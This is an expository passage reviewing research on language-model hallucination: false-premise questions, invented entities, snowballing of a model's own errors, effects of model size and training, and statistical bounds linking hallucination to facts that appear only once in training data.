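A method that doubts too much does little damage if most questions deserve doubt. Test sets often contain half or more false-premise questions, and some contain nothing else. To estimate the real share, Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a large collection of people's actual conversations with ChatGPT, and found a false premise in about 13%. They then combined each method's average scores on the two kinds of question in those proportions:

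overall score = 0.13 × (score on false-premise questions) + 0.87 × (score on sound questions)

Suppose that a model averages 2.0 on false-premise questions and 4.9 on sound ones when it answers normally, and 4.5 and 4.0 when it checks the premise first. On a test with equal numbers of each, checking scores higher, 4.25 to 3.45. With a more realistic mix, in which 13% of the questions have a false premise, normal answering scores higher, 4.52 to 4.07. Checking gains 2.5 points on each false-premise question and loses only 0.9 on each sound one, but there are nearly seven sound questions for every false-premise one.

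If 13 questions in a sample of only 100 had false premises, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 8% to 21%. Ordinary answering would do better than checking in the invented comparison anywhere in that range, because the two tie only when about 26% of questions have false premises. The interval accounts only for sampling error. People can also disagree about what counts as a false premise, and ChatGPT's users may ask different things from the users of a medical or legal service. Two earlier collections of natural questions had higher shares, 21% in the 2021 *Lightbulb* paper and 25% in CREPE. Wang and colleagues expect more false premises in medicine and law, where people often ask about things they know little about.

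The score also gives equal weight to points lost on sound questions and points lost on questions with a false premise. A needless objection wastes a reader's time, but a false belief about cancer treatment could lead someone to refuse it. In the invented comparison, checking would score better overall if points lost on false premises counted more than about 2.4 times as much as points lost on sound questions. That weighting seems quite plausible for a medical chatbot.

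Wang and colleagues find that ordinary answering has the best weighted score overall, but for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth, the prompt tuned on both kinds of question does about as well. Without documents, the scores calculated from their published marks are 4.63 for ordinary answering, 4.65 for the tuned prompt, and 1.66 for first deciding whether the question contains a false assumption. A developer who gives any weight to the extra harm of false medical beliefs would choose the tuned prompt.

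If only about 13% of questions rest on a false premise, a model that is uncertain about a premise will usually be right to accept it. Accommodation is therefore a reasonable policy in uncertain cases and a fault only when the model has good evidence against the premise.

### Premises that the model cannot check

Schulman counted the failure to question a premise as pattern completion, which assumes that the model could have known the premise was false. That assumption holds for the premise about Beethoven's Ninth, but many other premises are harder to check.

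Shafiei and colleagues built 700 questions whose false premises can be detected only by connecting several facts. One question is which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Nemati first carried Iran's flag at Rio in 2016. Hassan Yazdani won a freestyle gold for Iran there, but in the 74 kg class, so nobody fits the description. The answer choices were three real Iranian wrestlers, including Yazdani, and "I do not know".

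The best model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, chose "I do not know" on 46% of the questions. Gemini 2.0 Pro did so on 29%, GPT-4o on 23%, and the three small open models on 5% to 19%. Picking one of the four options at random would have given 25%. The models date from early 2025. A smaller Claude model was used to help write the questions, which may have affected Claude Sonnet 3.5's score.

"I do not know" can mean two things, so when a model gave that answer, Shafiei and colleagues asked whether it had lacked the knowledge to answer or had thought the question contained false information. Claude scored 23%, Gemini 26% and GPT-4o 25%. GPT-4o's second score is higher than its first, so the second must be a share of its abstentions rather than of all 700 questions. On that reading, Claude recognised the false premise in only about 11% of the questions. In most of its other abstentions, it reported that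 it hadn't known the answer. A model's account of its own choice isn't always reliable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many apparent successes on false-premise tests are admissions of ignorance.

The wrestling question is also hard to classify, because the same wrong choice of wrestler could come from pattern completion or from guessing. A model may have learned every fact it needs and still fail to combine them. If it can give the right Games and Yazdani's weight class when asked about each separately, it had the knowledge, and the error counts as pattern completion. If it never learned who carried the flag in Rio, it has no grounds for rejecting the premise and is guessing.

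A more extreme test uses things that don't exist. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 fake names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Octave of Florian". They threw out any name that appeared in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. They asked models whether each thing existed. They also asked what it meant, when it began or where it took place, which assumes that it exists. They counted any answer as a hallucination unless the model abstained or denied that the thing existed.

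Some models usually denied that an invented thing existed when asked directly, but often accommodated the false premise when a question assumed it was real. GPT-OSS 20B, at its low reasoning setting, treated only 5% of the invented events, places and creative works as real when asked whether they existed. When asked where they had taken place or where somebody had found them, it went along with the premise 80% of the time. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, the rates were 15% and 64%.

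The effect did not appear in every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 29% of the invented names in this group both when asked directly and when asked what they meant. The premise in the question about meaning seems to have made no difference, so the model's errors look like mistaken beliefs. Llama 3.1 8B treated 14% of invented technical terms as real when asked whether they existed but gave a date for fewer than 1%, the opposite of what accommodation predicts. Models as cautious as Llama also tended to abstain more on common, real concepts, so some of their success came from answering less often in general.

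Questions about meaning may exaggerate the problem somewhat. One of the invented terms, "levamisole dermatitis", combines the name of a real drug with the word for skin inflammation, so a doctor could reasonably work out what it would mean even if nobody had used it before. The date of an invented election can't be worked out this way.

Even when models rejected the false premise, they sometimes gave false information. Jung and Gonen read 64 of these abstentions and found that 36% included specific claims about related things that were presented as real. When they checked the claims, they found false or invented information in 17% of the 64. For example, a model may correctly report that it can't find a conference and then suggest another one that doesn't exist.

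A model could not have learned from its training data that the Octave of Florian is not a holiday. At most, it can detect that the name is unfamiliar, as it would be for a real but very obscure holiday. Jung and Gonen compared models' behaviour on invented, rare and common names. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and name type, abstention rates on invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with those on rare real names, but only 0.32 with those on common names. So a model that flatly replies "that doesn't exist" is guessing, and would be wrong if the name were real but rare. The safest reply is that the model has no information about the name, perhaps with a suggestion to search for it. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstain on invented names, probably because the search finds nothing.

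These cases have features of both guessing and pattern completion, the two sides of Schulman's division. When GPT-OSS 20B gives a location for an invented festival, it lacks the fact, as in guessing, because no such fact exists. But the model has enough information to answer that the festival doesn't exist when asked directly, and it still gives a location when the question assumes the festival is real, as in pattern completion. The form of the question therefore helps explain the false answer. More training data would not remove this cause, since there will always be names the model has never seen.

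## Experiments on continuing from an earlier error

A false premise can also come from the model's own answer. In snowballing, the model makes further false statements to stay consistent with an earlier one. Schulman counted this as pattern completion, which assumes that the model could have avoided the later statements. This assumption needs evidence, because two mistakes in a row may only mean that the model knows little about the subject.

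### How one wrong word leads to a false explanation

Suppose a user asks whether 9,677 is a prime number, meaning that it is divisible only by 1 and itself. The right answer is yes. People usually answer such a question before explaining, so a model's first word is very likely to be "Yes" or "No". To be sure which is right, the model would need to try possible divisors, but it must choose the first word in a single pass through its network, so its choice may be little better than a guess. Suppose it writes "No".

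The program adds "No" to the text, and the model predicts what comes next. After "No", people normally give a reason, and the reason a number isn't prime is usually given as a pair of factors. Retracting the "No" would be correct, but is much rarer. Since 9,677 is prime, any pair the model writes will be wrong. GPT-4 answered this question by claiming that 9,677 is 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

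The example comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They expected snowballing when a question leads the model to answer before explaining and when finding the answer takes several steps in sequence. They cite theoretical work showing that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can't solve certain step-by-step problems in one pass unless some widely believed conjectures in computer science are false. The theory applies only to problems above a certain size and doesn't show whether a four-digit number is big enough.

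### The 2023 experiment

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set was about whether a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the answer was always yes. The second was about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The third was about whether a traveller could get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities. The answer was always no in the second and third sets.

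ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, began its answers with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 96% of the time. Whenever the answer was wrong, the model then justified it. The researchers took the false claim from each justification, such as a nonexistent factor or flight, and asked the same model about it in a new session. On average across the three sets, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

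| Questions | Model | Wrong answers | False claims recognised | Wrong answers when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | ChatGPT | 68% | 37% | 0.4% |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 75% | 93% | 7% |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 87% | 74% | 0% |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 82% | 97% | 28% |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 88% | 94% | 4% |

ChatGPT recognised nearly all of its invented flights as wrong, but just over a third of its wrong factors. Checking a flight means looking it up in a list in the prompt, while checking a factor takes arithmetic. When a model also accepts the false claim when asked about it separately, ignorance is the simpler explanation for the error. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth, and it gave the same wrong college when asked separately. Zhang and colleagues didn't count such cases as snowballing.

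The recognition rates may be somewhat too high, because a model that tends to answer "no" will seem to recognise many false claims, as Gemini did with the premises about cancer. The senator questions partly check for this, because the researchers also asked about the true part of the claim. In one case, GPT-4 confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire but denied its earlier claim that he had attended the University of Pennsylvania.

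Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before answering. ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60% to 9%, and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%. The models could therefore find most of the answers when they didn't have to commit to one first. Even the initial "No" therefore seems to be partly pattern completion, since the models followed the usual order of answer and then explanation, and so answered before working out the problem.

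Prompting the models to reason first did not stop mistakes from spreading. GPT-4 made 58 errors with this prompt and recognised the false claim in 55 of them when asked about it separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of a city that had only two. It then had to name a third, so it invented one and used it in the next step.

Zhang and colleagues also raised the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, but error rates changed by less than two percentage points. One would expect this if the model gives most of the probability to the wrong first word, because a random draw will usually still pick that word, and the explanation then follows from it as before.

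### Planting an error to see what follows

When a model makes two related mistakes, the difficulty of the question may have caused both. To test whether the first mistake causes the second, researchers insert an error into a text and compare how the model continues it with how the model continues an otherwise identical text without the error. However, the inserted error may be unlike anything the model would have written, and so may be easier or harder for the model to detect.

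*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task that needed no outside knowledge. The model received a list of words, each with a number. In every turn it was given one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Failure on such a long task isn't by itself evidence of snowballing, because a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake.

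Sinha and colleagues therefore checked whether each addition was correct, even if the previous total was wrong. This accuracy also fell as the task went on. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models were no more resistant to earlier errors, but reasoning models (also called thinking models) were unaffected by them.

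In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that an error planted in the first sentence of a biography barely affected the accuracy of the rest. They had GPT-4o write biographies, changed a fact in the first sentence, and had the model write the rest again. In one biography, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The share of correct facts in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the share across everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

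Longer biographies were still less accurate, with 94.5% of facts correct at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model running out of facts it has learned well and moving on to details it has learned less well. They found that accuracy fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it wrote about several, which supports this explanation. If this is right, the later errors are guesses that a model would make even if everything before them were true.

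The two results are compatible because the planted errors affected what could truthfully follow in different ways. A wrong birth date doesn't require any other false statement, since Ford's films are the same whichever year he was born, but a wrong "No" about a prime number has no true justification. With the running total, a correct addition was always possible, yet accuracy fell, which suggests that a model can also imitate the general quality of the text before it. Sinha and colleagues suspect this comes from training to predict likely text, in which mistakes tend to follow mistakes.

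*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its working, and made it continue from there. In 45% of cases the model reached the right answer without mentioning the altered step, in 27% it openly corrected the step, and in 28% it gave a wrong answer. The model had solved the same problems before, so most of those wrong answers probably don't come from missing knowledge. The share of wrong answers depends on the classification method, and a simpler rule-based count put it at 43%.

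In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed whole failed attempts in the prompt. Across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, performance fell by 10% to 20%, and the new attempts resembled the failed ones in structure. The effect persisted when the model had outside feedback on the earlier attempt, and even when the model itself had correctly judged the attempt wrong. Copying seems a better description of this than a tendency to stay consistent, which can't easily explain why an attempt the model had already rejected would still affect the next one.

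A model's confidence doesn't reliably protect it from being misled by earlier mistakes, either. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured how often models solved each problem with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation, using 50 attempts per problem. If the mistakes affected only problems on which a model was already unreliable, the two success rates should be strongly correlated across problems. The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1.

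The widest comparison is *PHRBENCH* (2026), which tested 18 models on 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each question came with a short, relevant background passage that was either true or contained one false statement. The false versions lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%. The model openly corrected the false statement in fewer than 4% of its responses, accepted it in 41% and worked around it in the rest.

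These errors came from the prompt, so the benchmark is closer to the experiments on false premises than to the one on prime numbers. Among them, outdated scientific theories did almost no harm, while false descriptions of a problem's conditions did the most. Accepting an altered condition can be a reasonable way to accommodate the prompt.

A test with images gives clearer evidence that the model still has access to the truth. In *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a user and a model discuss a picture over six turns, and the user says something false about it in the third. Accuracy collapsed in the middle turns, even though the picture was available throughout, and recovered substantially in the last turn, when the user told the model to look closely at the image again. That instruction was also a hint that something was wrong, which may explain part of the recovery.

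### Errors the model made itself

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models treat their own errors differently from others by placing an error either in the model's own unfinished answer or in a message from outside. Most models corrected the error significantly less often when it was in their own answer. They also used fewer words that typically introduce a correction. On one set of mathematics problems, they used 180% more of these words when the error came from outside than when it was in their own answer.

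That main comparison used planted errors, but the benchmark also included mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. The models caught some of these when they were presented as somebody else's. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in older models in 2023. Adding the word "Wait" after an error made correction more likely, and "But" and "However" helped to a lesser degree. These words contain no information about the mistake and only make a correction a more natural way to continue, so their effect is good evidence that the model had the ability to correct the error and the earlier text was suppressing it.

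In ordinary conversations, models seem to repeat an earlier falsehood directly fairly rarely. *HalluHard* (2026) measured the share of incorrect references in a model's first answer to a research question that came up again in later turns. It was about 4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 5% for GPT-5, and 20% for GPT-5.2, or 12.5% with thinking turned on. This measure leaves out new false claims that build on an old one, so it may understate snowballing. But it may also include references that a model repeats because it would judge them to be real in any session, which wouldn't be snowballing.

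In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied how recent models reason after making a mistake. They built 125 interactive visual CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. They examined all 293 failed attempts by three models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B, in one round of the puzzles. Each failure resulted from one decisive wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. In 68% of the failures, this belief appeared within the first two steps.

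The models' reasoning included a doubt about the wrong belief at least once in 89% of the failed attempts, but the models dropped the belief by the end in only 7.5%. In 74% of the attempts, the model reported a detail that wasn't on the screen and that made the scene seem to fit the belief. Such fabricated details appeared in 58% of attempts in the shortest quarter by reasoning length and 85% in the longest, although harder puzzles may have caused both the longer reasoning and the fabrication.

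Finding the right answer often didn't help either. In 58 of the failed attempts, the models worked out all or most of the correct solution, but in 36 of those they went back to their original belief. In one puzzle about where a falling block would land, the model computed the right cell and stated it as its conclusion, but then submitted the cell it had chosen at the start because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

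Ding and colleagues examined only failed attempts. The 7.5% leaves out any case in which a model noticed its mistake and solved the puzzle, so these models' overall rate of self-correction could be higher. The three models succeeded in 82 of their 375 attempts in that round. Even if every success had begun with a wrong belief that the model later dropped, the models would have dropped only about 28% of their wrong beliefs. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the attempts, and one of the researchers checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 92% of them.

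### Does snowballing get worse in larger models?

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that larger models snowball faster. The main evidence comes from Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), supplemented by smaller sets of OLMo and Llama models. All the models wrote long answers without a thinking step. In most tests, Claude searched the web to decide whether each factual claim had support.

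One of Chakrabarti's measures is how much the share of false claims rises between the start and the end of an answer, relative to the share at the start:

relative rise = (share at the end − share at the start) / share at the start

On LongFact++, a set of 401 prompts on many subjects, the relative rise was about three times as large for the 32-billion-parameter model as for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. But larger models begin with fewer false claims, so the same rise in percentage points is a larger relative rise for them. Multiplying the first two columns gives the approximate rise in percentage points.

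| Qwen3 size | False claims at the start | Relative rise | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 17 |

There is no clear increase in points from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The largest model makes false claims about 28% of the time by the end of its answer, which is still better than the 38% at which the 1.7-billion-parameter model starts. It is therefore misleading to call the larger models "less reliable" on this test.

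The results on the other two sets of prompts are more favourable to Chakrabarti. On biographies, the rise was about 5 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 20 at 14 billion and 32 at 32 billion. On subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots, it was 22, 17 and 40 points. Both sets are small, with 64 biographies and 48 conversation subjects, and the increase is uneven. The smaller models also had little room to get worse on biographies, where the 1.7-billion model began with 90% of its claims false.

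A rise in errors over the course of an answer doesn't have to come from snowballing. Zhao and colleagues' explanation also predicts it, since a model that has used up its best-known facts will make more errors whatever it wrote before. Chakrabarti's other measure is a more direct test because it compares how often a claim is false after a false claim with how often it is false after a true one, using only answers that contain both kinds of claim.

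For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 74% of claims were false after a true claim and 80% after a false one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and 50%. The added risk grew from 6 to 21 percentage points, so this increase isn't just an effect of dividing by a smaller number. But the added risk was already 20 points for the second-smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and stayed almost level for larger ones. The smallest model's error rate after true claims was already 74%, so it could have risen by at most 26 points.

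The false claims may also cluster because some parts of a subject are harder than others. A model that lacks information about where a minor chemist went to school probably also lacks information about who taught her, and it would get both wrong even if neither error affected the other. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring errors in GPT-4o's biographies, which corresponds to an added risk of roughly 10 percentage points. They measured each claim against the average for its own answer, which removes more of the difference between easy and hard subjects.

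To test cause and effect, Chakrabarti intervened while the model was writing. A stronger model from the same family ran alongside and gave its own probability for each possible next token. For each token *x*, the disagreement between the models is

δ(*x*) = log(probability from the writing model) − log(probability from the stronger model).

The average of δ, weighted by the writing model's probabilities, measures how much the two models differ overall. Chakrabarti calls the variance of δ "risk". Risk is high when the two models give similar probabilities to most tokens but very different probabilities to a few. Whenever the stronger model gave an unusually high probability to a token that the writing model gave a low probability, the program adjusted the writing model's probabilities for a couple of tokens. This reduced the risk without changing the average of δ.

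This cut the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share fell from about 35% to 13%. Holding the average fixed was meant to stop the stronger model from passing on the right answers. But the stronger model's probabilities still determined when to intervene and which tokens became less likely, so the smaller model still benefited from the stronger model's knowledge. The drop in errors therefore doesn't show that snowballing caused the original ones. The Qwen and OLMo tests also used only about 20 answers per model. Chakrabarti reports results from the best setting for each model, chosen afterwards, as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve.

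A second version of the intervention acted only on the words between two consecutive false claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. The comparison is weak because Chakrabarti selected cases in which the second claim was false, so the error rate without the intervention was 100%. Letting the model try again without the intervention would also have produced some true claims. For the 8-billion-parameter model, only half of the claims that follow a false one are normally false, yet 61% to 67% of the selected claims were still false after the intervention. The selected cases may have been harder than average, but unless they are also retried without the intervention, it's difficult to credit it with the reduction in false claims.

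Other experiments don't agree on the effect of size. In *PHRBENCH*, a false statement lowered accuracy by 4 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and by 8 points in the 72-billion version. But accuracy with true background was also twice as high in the larger model, so both models lost about 15% of their right answers. In the Qwen3 family, the proportion of right answers lost grew from 5% at 8 billion parameters to 19% at 235 billion. The larger models also openly corrected the false statement more often, in 39% of responses at 235 billion parameters compared with 26% at 8 billion.

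By contrast, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that larger models were less affected by errors planted in mathematical working. Success rates fell by an average of 78% in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 42% in larger ones. A larger model gets more answers right to begin with, so its score can fall further, but it is also better at detecting errors. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the task and on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the original score.

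### Teaching a model to backtrack

If a model continues from its errors because retractions are rare in its training text, an obvious remedy is to add more retractions. Zhang and colleagues proposed training on examples that give a wrong solution, admit the mistake and then give the right solution. According to Schulman's account, example answers should also help with this kind of error.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. They masked the errors during training so that the models wouldn't learn to make them. Performance didn't improve significantly, even on simple artificial tasks. Sometimes a model flagged its own error and then repeated it.

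Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between inserted errors and the ones a model makes itself. A model can learn to spot inserted errors without learning to spot its own, and this happened even when the inserted errors covered the model's own types of error well. Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because it rewards the model's own attempts, including those where it recovers from an error. So Schulman may have been too optimistic about training on example answers, even for errors that the model has the knowledge to avoid.

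Results from reasoning models, which developers usually train this way, support the idea for tasks with checkable steps. The thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested ignored earlier mistakes in the running total. DeepSeek R1 was the only model in the 2025 experiment on mathematical working that didn't lose much accuracy after a planted error. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since thinking models also write far more text before they answer, which gives them more chances to notice a mistake.

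Models that reason at length also failed in *TuringSpace*. A misread picture, like a mistaken fact, may give a model few signs that something is wrong. When these models did switch to the right belief, it was almost always because the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved, and doubt alone rarely changed the outcome. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that extra training and removing faulty material from the prompt each recovered only part of the lost performance.

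Developers can also stop an error before later steps build on it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, set up four models in sequence to extract figures from company filings, analyse them, write a report and review it. They planted 346 wrong numbers after the first stage. GPT-4o, auditing without the filings, flagged 72% of them at that point but only 51% in the final report, where they had turned into growth rates and explanations. When a program compared figures with the source after every stage, 16% of the errors survived, compared with 58% when it ran only at the end.

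The later models in that chain never saw the filings, so they couldn't have detected the wrong numbers. Errors spread because these models relied on an earlier stage's output, and more careful behaviour alone would not have supplied the missing facts. The design of the comparison also favours early checks, since a check at the end had no later stage to pass a correction to.

### Why "lie" is too strong a word

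GPT-4 gave 13 × 745 as a factorisation but, in another session, correctly answered that 13 isn't a factor. This doesn't show that it lied, because a lie requires the speaker to know that a statement is false while making it, and the two answers came from separate runs of the network on different text. The direct question prompts it to work out whether 13 divides the number. After "No", it only has to produce something that looks like a factorisation, and it may never do the division. Similarly, a student who bluffs the last line of a proof may see the mistake as soon as a teacher points to it.

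Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reserve "deception" for cases with evidence of deliberate concealment or strategic misrepresentation. A model can give a false answer, stick to it and contradict itself without meeting that standard. They suggest testing whether the answer changes when the incentives change, and whether the model had access to the relevant information when it answered. The separate session shows that GPT-4 could reject the factor when asked, which is enough to classify the error as pattern completion. To call it a lie, a researcher would also need evidence that the model was already treating 13 as a false factor when it wrote "13 × 745".

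## The statistical argument: why gaps in knowledge produce wrong answers

GPT-4 could reject 13 as a factor of 9,677 when asked directly, but a model that never learned someone's birthday can't recall it, however the question is asked. Statistics can explain how often a model will lack such facts and why, after pretraining alone, it gives wrong answers instead of abstaining.

### Estimating what the training data left out

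*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) analyses facts that it calls arbitrary because no rule determines them. Its example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Birthdays are also arbitrary. By contrast, a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison.

A model can learn an arbitrary fact only by reading it, so the first step is to estimate how many such facts are missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to do this from the data alone, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Imagine a training set of ten notices, each giving one person's birthday. Ada's birthday appears three times, Ben's and Cara's twice each, and Dov's, Elif's and Finn's once each. Three of the ten notices give a birthday that appears only once, so the singleton rate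 is 3/10. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next notice from the same source has roughly a 30% chance of being about somebody new.

We can see why by removing each notice in turn and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. They do for the seven notices about Ada, Ben and Cara, but not for the three about Dov, Elif and Finn. So in three cases out of ten, the removed notice is about someone the others don't mention, and an eleventh notice should be about someone new roughly as often.

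Ten notices are far too few for an accurate estimate, but the likely error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. The estimate may be slightly low on real text. *Forking* (2026) used it to predict how often a short word sequence would continue in a way that never appeared in a training text of about 50 million tokens. The predictions were 6% to 14% below the measured rate, though they were for word sequences rather than facts.

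Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts appear only once even in training data drawn from the entire web, because developers deliberately remove duplicates and because the minutes of public meetings and many ordinary posts contain details that nobody repeats. In many kinds of data, the share of items that appear once also stays roughly constant as the collection grows. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) attributes the resulting hallucinations to the long tail of the training data.

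### Why a calibrated model fills the gaps

A model trained on the ten notices should assign a probability of about 30% to a future notice being about someone else. If it generates notices in the same proportions, about 30% of them will be about people who aren't in its training data. Their birthdays can't be inferred from that data, so 364 out of 365 of those notices will be wrong, and the model's overall error rate will be just under 30%. A model that only copied the ten notices would make no errors, but it would predict future notices poorly because it would give no probability to notices about anyone else.

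Kalai and Vempala prove a general version of this. They assume that the training data contains no falsehoods, that there are far more false possibilities than true ones, and that every possibility missing from the data is equally likely to be true. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

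Miscalibration here measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in real text. The third term is tiny for lunches, because the meals that never happened far outnumber those that did. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, larger than most plausible singleton rates, so this version of the bound is almost uninformative for birthdays. The assumption that all missing facts are equally likely is also strict. Kalai and Vempala relax it somewhat and note that a model might hallucinate less about people who eat the same lunch every day, because it could learn the habit.

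Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between hallucination and the singleton rate in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly in line with the singleton rate. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, hallucination fell by half in some cases. Calibration got worse as hallucination fell, as the bound predicts.

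### Using a model to judge answers

The 2023 result covers only arbitrary facts and doesn't account for questions or for "I don't know" as an answer. Kalai and colleagues derive it in a more general way in their 2025 paper, and again in *Nature* in 2026. They start from the idea that writing valid answers is harder than recognising them, since a model that writes only valid answers must in effect reject all the invalid ones.

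To make this exact, they set a test. Half of its answers come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are wrong answers picked at random. The model acts as a judge and accepts any answer to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers. Its error rate as a writer then obeys

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The symbols mean the following:

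- err is the share of the model's own answers that are wrong.
- err_iiv is the share of test answers that it misjudges. The letters stand for "is it valid".
- |V| is the number of valid answers to a question, and |E| is the number of wrong ones. If these vary between questions, the bound uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E|.
- δ is the difference between the share of the model's own answers that lie above the cut-off of 1/|E| and the share of training answers that do.

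The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake. The judge accepts a wrong answer only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. That answer has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the test, because wrong answers make up half of the test and are equally likely. The model therefore writes each wrongly accepted answer at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

The judge rejects a valid answer when the model gives it a probability at or below the cut-off of 1/|E|. Rejected valid answers are twice as common in the training text as in the test, because only half of the test comes from the training text. A calibrated model gives answers at or below the cut-off the same total probability as the training text does, to within δ. At most |V| of these answers are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid answers account for no more than |V|/|E| of the model's total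 and wrong answers must make up the rest.

For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misjudges 10% of the test answers and δ is 0.02, then

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0.02 ≈ 0.17,

so at least 17% of its answers about birthdays will be wrong.

If the training data lacked the birthdays behind 20% of the questions, we would expect an err_iiv of 10%. Nothing in training depended on those dates, so Kalai and colleagues imagine drawing them at random after training. Suppose the judge accepts k of the 365 possible dates for one of these people. It will reject the true date with probability (365 − k)/365 and accept a random false date with probability k/365. These probabilities add up to 1, and each applies to half of the test, so the judge is wrong about these people half the time, whatever k is. Errors on half of 20% of the test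 give an err_iiv of 10%, and doubling that gives the share of questions whose birthdays were missing.

The Good-Turing estimate links that 20% to the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts a term for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, from this bound, where N is the number of training examples. The term is about half a percentage point for a billion examples but nearly 12 points for a million, so the guarantee is weak for small training sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the bound. Missing facts therefore make errors unavoidable at roughly the singleton rate, and any errors beyond that need another explanation.

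Pretraining should keep δ small, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues gave for calibration in general. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which the model's predictions would improve if the model began to scale all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down together. A nonzero δ therefore means that training has not yet reached its best point.

### Which errors pretraining produces

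Since the bound assumes perfect training data, removing every falsehood from the web would not prevent these errors. Adding more examples of "I don't know" isn't enough either. If 10% of the birthday questions in the training text are answered "I don't know", a model can stay calibrated by giving that answer for 10% of the birthdays it hasn't learned and guessing the rest. The model would match how often writers say "I don't know" without learning when it should say so itself, which was Schulman's worry about imitating human answers.

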